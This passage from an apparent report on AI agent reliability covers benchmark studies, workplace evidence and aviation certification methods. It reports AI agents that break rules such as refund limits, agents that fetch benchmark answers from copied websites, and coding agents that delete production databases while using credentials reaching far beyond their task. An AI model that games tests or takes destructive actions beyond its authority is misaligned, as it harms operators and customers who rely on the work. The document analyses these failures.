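The two agents differ most in calibration and in keeping to the rules. Rabanser and colleagues found that both had improved noticeably in recent models, while consistency and discrimination had improved little. The least accurate agent scores almost as well on outcome consistency as the most accurate one, but mainly because it repeatedly fails at the same tasks.

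Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of going about a task, so its attempts vary more. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied, which makes them hard to budget for.

The weak discrimination scores matter most to an employer who wants to refer doubtful cases to a person, as Chow's rule recommends. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence barely separated its successes from its failures. Its Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, was 0.81. It would have scored about 0.84 by reporting 80 percent confidence on every task. An employer would have learned more from the agent's average success rate than from its confidence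 in each answer.

Most agents performed well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but some did much worse when the request was reworded. The weakest agent's success rate fell to 76 percent of its normal level. This is a serious fault in a customer service agent, because customers phrase the same request in different ways.

On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But on the dashboard, ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or lower. Under the study's formula, this means their violations averaged medium severity or worse. The best agents broke rules on about 1 percent of tasks. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month would break a rule about 100 times a month.

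The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, a much narrower spread than for accuracy. Across models spanning 24 months, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. τ-bench's customer-service tasks may be easier to do consistently because they are more structured. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models from their companies in the Princeton study, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

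#### Limits of the study

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work people might give an agent, and 26 customer service tasks are very few. The researchers also used one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and better software might have made the same models more reliable. The safety scores depend on an AI judge, which can make mistakes.

The test setup also had faults. While preparing the final version, the researchers found three ways in which agents could get GAIA's answers. Some agents had gone straight to websites that hosted copies. A missing software component had also made the agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems, but such faults can easily make an agent look better or worse than it is.

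Consistency is also not always desirable. An agent that offers the same ideas every time is poor at brainstorming, and one that tries different approaches may cope better with unexpected obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to leave out or reweight any measure that doesn't suit the job.

### Whether more capability would be enough

Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability needs to be studied separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be unnecessary for an agent that was always right, since it would also be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

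The reply's weakest point is the one about harder benchmarks. Harder benchmarks don't make an airline's refund requests harder to handle. If a job stays the same, agents may become accurate enough that their remaining errors cost less than measuring and managing those errors would.

How accurate an agent must be before its unpredictability stops mattering depends on the stakes. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent that is right 99 percent of the time and fails unpredictably the rest of the time. They argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 percent accurate, and they don't think agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut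 in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

The dashboard partly supports the sceptic. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores. Part of the link comes from the scoring, since the Brier score tends to rise as an agent gets more tasks right. But an employer benefits from fewer failures even if the remaining ones are no easier to predict.

METR's original study of long tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, even attributes recent progress mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. This conflicts with the Princeton findings partly because the two studies use "reliability" differently. An agent that makes fewer mistakes during a task will finish more long tasks, which the Princeton study counts as higher accuracy. Its reliability measures are meant to capture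 what accuracy leaves out, such as whether the agent would succeed again on the same task.

### Task length at 50 and 80 percent success

METR measures the progress of AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which that chance is 80 percent. Both horizons describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

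The 80 percent horizon is much shorter. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and at 25 minutes for 80 percent, less than a fifth as long, according to figures quoted in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. The reported length is presumably the 50 percent horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

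The matching 80 percent horizon has to be estimated. METR has found very similar trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still holds, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of about 7 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extends METR's data using a general index of AI capability and estimates an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, nearly four times as long.

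Naam mainly argues that either figure would be far too high for ordinary work. Naam calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times the 80 percent horizon in OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of agents, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon in Google's data, which implies about 9 minutes. When Naam compares models of equal capability, the ratios are smaller but still large, at 33 and 41.

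Some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covered the overall quality of the work instead of automatic tests alone. The comparison also depends on what employees ask for. For example, if a quarter of the requests at every task length are impossible, no agent can reach 80 percent success at any length.

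The horizons are also imprecise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Within that range, which includes GPT-5's 80 percent horizon, a small change in an agent's success rate can therefore move its horizon a long way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that errors in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

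#### Rare failures

Neither horizon shows how often an agent fails on work that it nearly always gets right. An 80 percent horizon allows one failure in five. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Extending the curve doesn't solve the problem, because curves that roughly agree in the middle can differ widely at the ends. If an agent succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, and its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did on METR's curve, it would reach 99 percent on tasks of about 9 minutes. Under Ord's assumption of a constant chance of failure per minute, it would reach 99 percent on tasks of 35 minutes. For 99.99 percent success, the two estimates are about 2 seconds and 21 seconds.

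More attempts would help, but current benchmarks have too few tasks and attempts to establish reliability for high-stakes work. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. A full evaluation involves roughly 1,000 attempts. Even if all of them succeeded, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.3 percent, and repeated attempts at the same task provide weaker evidence than attempts at different ones. Aviation's numerical limits on failure rates are at least thousands of times lower.

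A time horizon also doesn't measure how serious failures are. METR scores each task as a success or a failure, so an agent that stops halfway through a job gets the same score as one that deletes the customer's files.

### Newer models

Models released after the Princeton study have shown greater capability, but their weaknesses vary with the kind of work. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

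METR's November tests included more work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of AI capability. These judgements of quality don't show whether a model that does a task well once would do it well again.

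OpenAI's figures for its own research are more useful for dividing up work because they separate kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A manager could not tell from the 46 percent alone which jobs to hand over, but could use the breakdown to give agents the checks and leave the inference code to engineers, although about one check in five would still go wrong.

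## Workplace and market studies: where partial quality is enough

A benchmark score doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the work. Better evidence comes from tests against paid professionals, from firms and marketplaces where people already use AI, and from records of mistakes that nobody caught in time. Where people accept imperfect output, at least one of four conditions usually holds: the output is easy to check, errors are easy to undo, one success in many tries is enough, or the alternative is poor. Each condition has exceptions, often because the person using the machine isn't the one who has to correct its work.

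### AI against paid professionals

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals have already completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and 3D models. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

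When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Unlike in METR's software tests, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the professional longer. They still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

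A low pass rate can still be worthwhile if failed attempts are cheap. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average professional's fee. Fable 5 would be cheaper than the professional only if it spent less than about $92 per project on average, and this excludes the cost of finding the acceptable results among the failures.

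Finding the flaws in automated work takes skill. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models' work matched that of human evaluators. On GPT-5.5's work, the judge passed 17.9 percent of projects and the human evaluators passed 6.25 percent, so at least 65 percent of the projects the judge accepted were not good enough. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model that didn't match it. A client would discover this only by opening the 3D file.

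In *GDPval* (2025), a similar test from OpenAI, the strongest models came close to matching professionals on tasks from government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

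Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work come closer to a whole job and include graphic design and research planning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in an earlier round scored 65 percent on average. This partial score doesn't show whether a colleague could bring the work up to standard in ten minutes or would have to start again.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If this continues, AI should become good enough for low-stakes work first and for more demanding work later.

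### Translation and other small jobs

Without rough machine translation or rough live captioning, people would often have no translation or captions. Few people would hire a translator to read a hotel review or a message from a foreign relative. Data from freelance marketplaces can't show how much people gain from these uses, because nobody would have posted a job for them.

Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million projects on the freelance platform Upwork in 2025. Translation postings fell by 20 percent and writing postings by 32 percent. Upwork's managers said that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. These contracts typically involve work such as translating an ordinary document or writing a few product descriptions, which a client can now do with a chatbot instead of paying a freelancer.

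Some of the lost translation work may reflect a weaker market rather than AI, since postings of all kinds on Upwork fell by 19.1 percent in the first half of 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. The study found a smaller effect, with demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI falling by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release.

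Siddiq and Zhang also found that, in those fields, freelancers' profiles, education, work history and ratings became 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients may have decided that AI lets a cheaper freelancer do acceptable work. They may also have stopped trusting polished profiles, since AI can write them.

Beginners lose most from this change. According to Huxiu, entry-level projects fell from nearly 15 percent of Upwork's postings in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025. If translators used to learn on small jobs where mistakes did little harm, there may later be fewer experts to check machine translations of difficult texts.

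### Programming and the limits of checking

Programming ought to suit an imperfect machine, because programmers can test code before anyone uses it and undo most mistakes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the product.

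The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month each in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month. By this stricter measure, AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

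Human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mainly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and that the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

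The usual signs of lower quality did not appear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost human reviews had caught few faults, or the AI reviewers caught most of the same ones. But He and colleagues warn that their measures do not capture outages, undiscovered defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. These problems could take years to appear, and the study ended less than a year after the order.

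AI also moved work from the people who write code to those who check it. Developers could produce a change faster, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes similar pressure at other organisations and warns that it can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some in the industry see human review as a bottleneck to remove. The software company StrongDM, for example, tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code. Others insist that a person must remain accountable at every step.

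#### From code to finished software

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product:

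| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

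For a stage that depends equally on code and human effort, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3),

where code, effort and output all start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. Beyond that point, the firm gains more from faster checking than from faster writing.

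The company that He and colleagues studied got around this limit by automating more of the checking. The doubling there was in the number of pull requests, though, and the study did not measure how much finished software reached customers. The GitHub study counts releases but leaves out most software that companies build for internal use.

### When one success in many tries is enough

A designer who asks an image generator for 20 posters can throw away 19. The high failure rate does little harm because the designer can recognise a good poster at a glance. Apps and songs are harder to sort because people must spend time on each one to find out whether it is good.

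Demirer and colleagues looked for a benefit to users in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. A rising share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have had time to find the good ones, and the study doesn't establish which.

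Music shows an even larger gap between supply and demand. By July 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of new uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). But Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported in April that AI music made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and that 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent. These figures imply that genuine listening to AI music accounted for 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

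The low share doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and credits its own measures for the low share, and any new track competes with decades of existing music. But the figures do show that music can be made cheaply without meeting a demand. Deezer also bears the cost of the surplus, because it had to build software to detect the tracks and stop paying for fraudulent streams.

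### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can easily check a citation by looking up the case, but many don't. Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually precedents that don't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged.

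The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries. Those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, so these counts don't give an error rate.

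Legal research tools also invent material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in tools that look up documents before answering. If a lawyer relied on ten answers from such a tool and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were sound would be between 2 and 16 percent. The tool could still save time in finding cases, but the lawyer would still need to read them.

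The penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a payment in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was about $110,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised.

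A $3,000 penalty may be too small to make every lawyer check. If checking a brief costs $300 of a lawyer's time, skipping it saves the lawyer money on average whenever the chance of having to pay the penalty is below 10 percent. But this calculation leaves out the harm to others. An opposing lawyer has to search for cases that don't exist, a judge has to deal with the false citations before turning to the dispute, and the client's case may suffer.

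Courts sometimes make the offender pay for this work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York, who had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another case, in which the court awarded more than $55,000 for the time opposing lawyers spent on AI fabrications. If the award would be $55,000, the $300 check is worth making when the chance of having to pay is more than about one in 180.

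Clients can have much more than money at stake. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT generated fake police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

The court cases also show why the lack of a good alternative doesn't always justify poor quality. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, more than lawyers do. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, a chatbot may be the only legal help available. But an invented precedent also makes work for the other side and the court, whereas a bad caption mainly affects the viewer who chose to use it.

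### A deleted database

In April 2026, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident register, the agent misinterpreted a routine task and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

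PocketOS could not easily undo the deletion because its hosting company, Railway, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data. One command erased both, which made this a common-cause failure. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the agent had access to credentials that worked far beyond the test environment where the task began. PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed these arrangements more than the model.

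Botcrawl reports that Railway eventually recovered the data, but PocketOS had meanwhile been working from an old backup with large gaps. Although the loss was temporary, the customers still had to manage without the service.

Other companies have had similar accidents. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a deletion at the course provider DataTalks.Club by an agent that was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The owner, Grigorev, paid for faster customer support and got the data back within 24 hours.

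An agent that is safe enough to edit code can still be too unreliable to hold credentials that can erase a database.

After these accidents, people mostly changed the systems around the agent. Railway began delaying deletions so that customers could reverse them. Grigorev kept the same agent but added backups in more places, tested them daily, and turned on deletion protection. These changes greatly reduce the damage from a wrong command, though they don't make the agent less likely to issue one. Cutting the loss from each failure by 90 percent reduces the expected loss as much as cutting the failure rate by 90 percent, and for a database, limiting the loss is probably much easier.

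## Aviation certification: permitted failure rates and the problem of proving them

Because a crash can't be undone, aviation regulators make manufacturers show in advance that dangerous failures will be rare. The worse a failure would be, the rarer it must be. The main rule for large airliners is section 25.1309, which has the same number in the American and European rulebooks and applies to almost every system on board.

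### How severity sets the permitted rate

The FAA's guidance on section 25.1309, which uses the same terms as EASA's, sorts failures into five classes by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
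| Major | Much more work for the pilots, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The limit for each class of failure, from minor to catastrophic, is 100 times stricter than the one before. If the limits were meant to keep expected loss equal across classes, they would imply that a catastrophic failure is a million times as bad as a minor one. But catastrophic is the highest class, so the limit is the same whether a failure would kill two people or 400.

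A failure's class depends on its effects, whether or not the rules require the equipment. Airliners must have a public address system, yet losing it may be only a minor failure. Autopilots are optional under the same rules, but a faulty one can cause a catastrophe. The class also depends on the circumstances of the failure. If an autopilot switches itself off with a loud warning, the pilots have plenty of time to take over in cruise but very little just above the runway.

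Data on how often parts fail are imprecise, so the FAA may accept a calculated failure rate up to three times the limit in the two most severe classes. But a calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The one-in-a-billion limit dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators started from an estimate that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10 percent of these to the aircraft's systems, and reasoned that system failures in a new design should cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

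Checking this total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which the regulators considered impractical. They assumed instead that an airliner had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, in *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, called the figure of 100 an arbitrary assumption. If a modern airliner had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the regulators intended.

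A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour can still become likely enough to matter if the aircraft type flies enough. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 6 percent chance of occurring in that time, and a hundred such conditions would cause six accidents on average.

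Airliners have done much better than the original calculation allowed. At one accident per 10 million hours, system failures alone would have caused about eight severe accidents in the 78.3 million hours that jets flew in 2025. Boeing lists three fatal accidents from all causes that year. The FAA says its limits are not goals for the accident rate, and it has kept them because aircraft designed to meet them have had an acceptable record.

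EASA plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

### Single failures, hidden failures and shared causes

Designers must assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however low the probability, and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a manufacturer may ignore a failure if any experienced person would agree that it would not happen, but cannot use a probability calculation to make that case.

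A catastrophe should therefore require at least two independent failures, which lets ordinary parts meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two pumps, each pump fails independently once in 100,000 hours, and both are working at the start of a one-hour flight. The chance that both will fail during that flight is one in 10 billion.

The calculation changes if one pump may have failed weeks ago without anyone noticing. In an example from the FAA's guidance, a backup has a one-in-1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed. The part it backs up must then fail no more than once in a million hours, because

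(1 in 1,000) × (1 in 1,000,000) = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

Older American regulations allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure, combined with one other failure, could cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, requires manufacturers to limit this risk. EASA had adopted similar requirements in January 2020.

Two pumps also give little protection if one leak can disable both. The FAA treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows that they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include a fire, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and a mistake in design or maintenance.

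### Software assurance levels

Software fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, not because it wears out as a pump does. It may work for years before an unusual combination of inputs exposes the mistake. Identical copies contain the same mistake, so those inputs make them all fail together.

Engineers can test a simple system in every state. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because engineers may be unable to list all its states or run enough tests to cover them. It relies instead on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes that is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm.

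For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, which has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no safety effect. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. At Levels A to C, developers must trace requirements through the design to the code and check that their tests exercise the code. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is closed, for example, the tests must show that changing either condition alone stops it from acting.

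Meeting Level A of DO-178C gives engineers reasons to believe that few serious mistakes remain in the software. It does not establish that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the standard doesn't assign failure rates to its levels. Specialists have disagreed for decades about whether such reasons can justify confidence in so low a failure rate.

### Why testing cannot prove the target

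Suppose a system fails at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). After a clean test, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of r at which a clean test would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

This is the rule that limited what 1,000 successful attempts could show about an AI agent. Applied to aircraft, it gives the following test times:

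| Limit to prove | Hours without a failure | Time with 100 test systems running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Major: 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous: 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic: 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Even the world's whole jet fleet has not flown enough hours to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. Boeing counts 1.969 billion flight hours since 1959. If the same system had operated for all of those hours without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 1.5 per billion hours. At the 2025 rate of flying, the required 3 billion hours would take 38 years to accumulate. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant design change would make the earlier hours much weaker evidence.

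Simulators can run many tests faster than real time. They help most when engineers know which conditions are dangerous and how often they occur. A simulator cannot show how a system handles a situation that the simulator's designers left out.

#### Butler and Finelli

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method could solve this problem. Testing the finished program takes too long. Fixing faults as tests reveal them and projecting the improvement forward also takes an impractical amount of testing to reach such low rates.

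They also considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. The reliability of this arrangement depends on how often the versions fail together. Knight and Leveson had tested this in 1986 by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult.

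Even a small overlap in the failures of two programs makes them fail together much more often. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1 percent of failures affect both programs, they fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate permitted for a catastrophic failure.

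The pair would meet the limit only if no more than one in 10,000 failures of one program also affected the other. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 failures of one program, none of them shared with the other. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take about 3 billion hours, as long as testing the pair directly.

#### Littlewood and Strigini

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), but they asked how confident a reasonable person should be. Someone who knows little about a system and has watched it run for t hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running for another t hours. In a simple version of their model, the chance that it survives a further x hours is

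t / (t + x).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one is 50 percent. The chance of another 60 million failure-free hours, the lifetime of the imaginary fleet above, is about 0.02 percent.

Justifying more confidence requires other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, the record of similar products, or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini thought all of these were worthwhile but could not support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A proof, for example, doesn't help if the specification is wrong. They advised designers to avoid systems whose safety depends on such a claim.

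### Replies to the testing problem

Regulators let manufacturers calculate a system's failure rate instead of proving it by testing the whole system. Manufacturers measure the failure rates of physical parts, which are high enough to measure, and calculate how often independent parts will fail together. The FAA restricts its probability figures to hazards that engineers can treat statistically. This is a good defence of certification for pumps and wires, but it leaves design mistakes, the most difficult part of the problem, to judgement.

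Design evidence can be strong when software is simple. If a program is short enough for engineers to examine completely, they may have good reason to think it contains no dangerous fault. This differs from thinking it has a fault that seldom matters, because a fault-free program does not become more likely to fail as the fleet flies more hours.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed a complex system paired with a simple monitor that can step in to keep things safe. If the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor contains any relevant fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most about one in 10 million. The calculation does not assume that two faulty programs fail independently. But engineers still have to justify the one-in-1,000 figure, and the monitor needs a safe action to take, and there may be none in the last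 seconds before touchdown.

The safety record is the best argument for the existing approach. Jets have relied on software for decades, and fatal accidents are rarer than the regulators of the 1960s assumed. But those aircraft had two pilots, backup systems and designs that changed gradually, and engineers corrected faults after incidents. The record supports the practice as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence that a new kind of system would be safe without one of those protections.

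### What machine learning breaks

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. To build a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, developers show it many labelled images and adjust millions of numbers, called weights, until it usually marks the runway correctly. Developing a system this way undermines several of the methods used to certify software.

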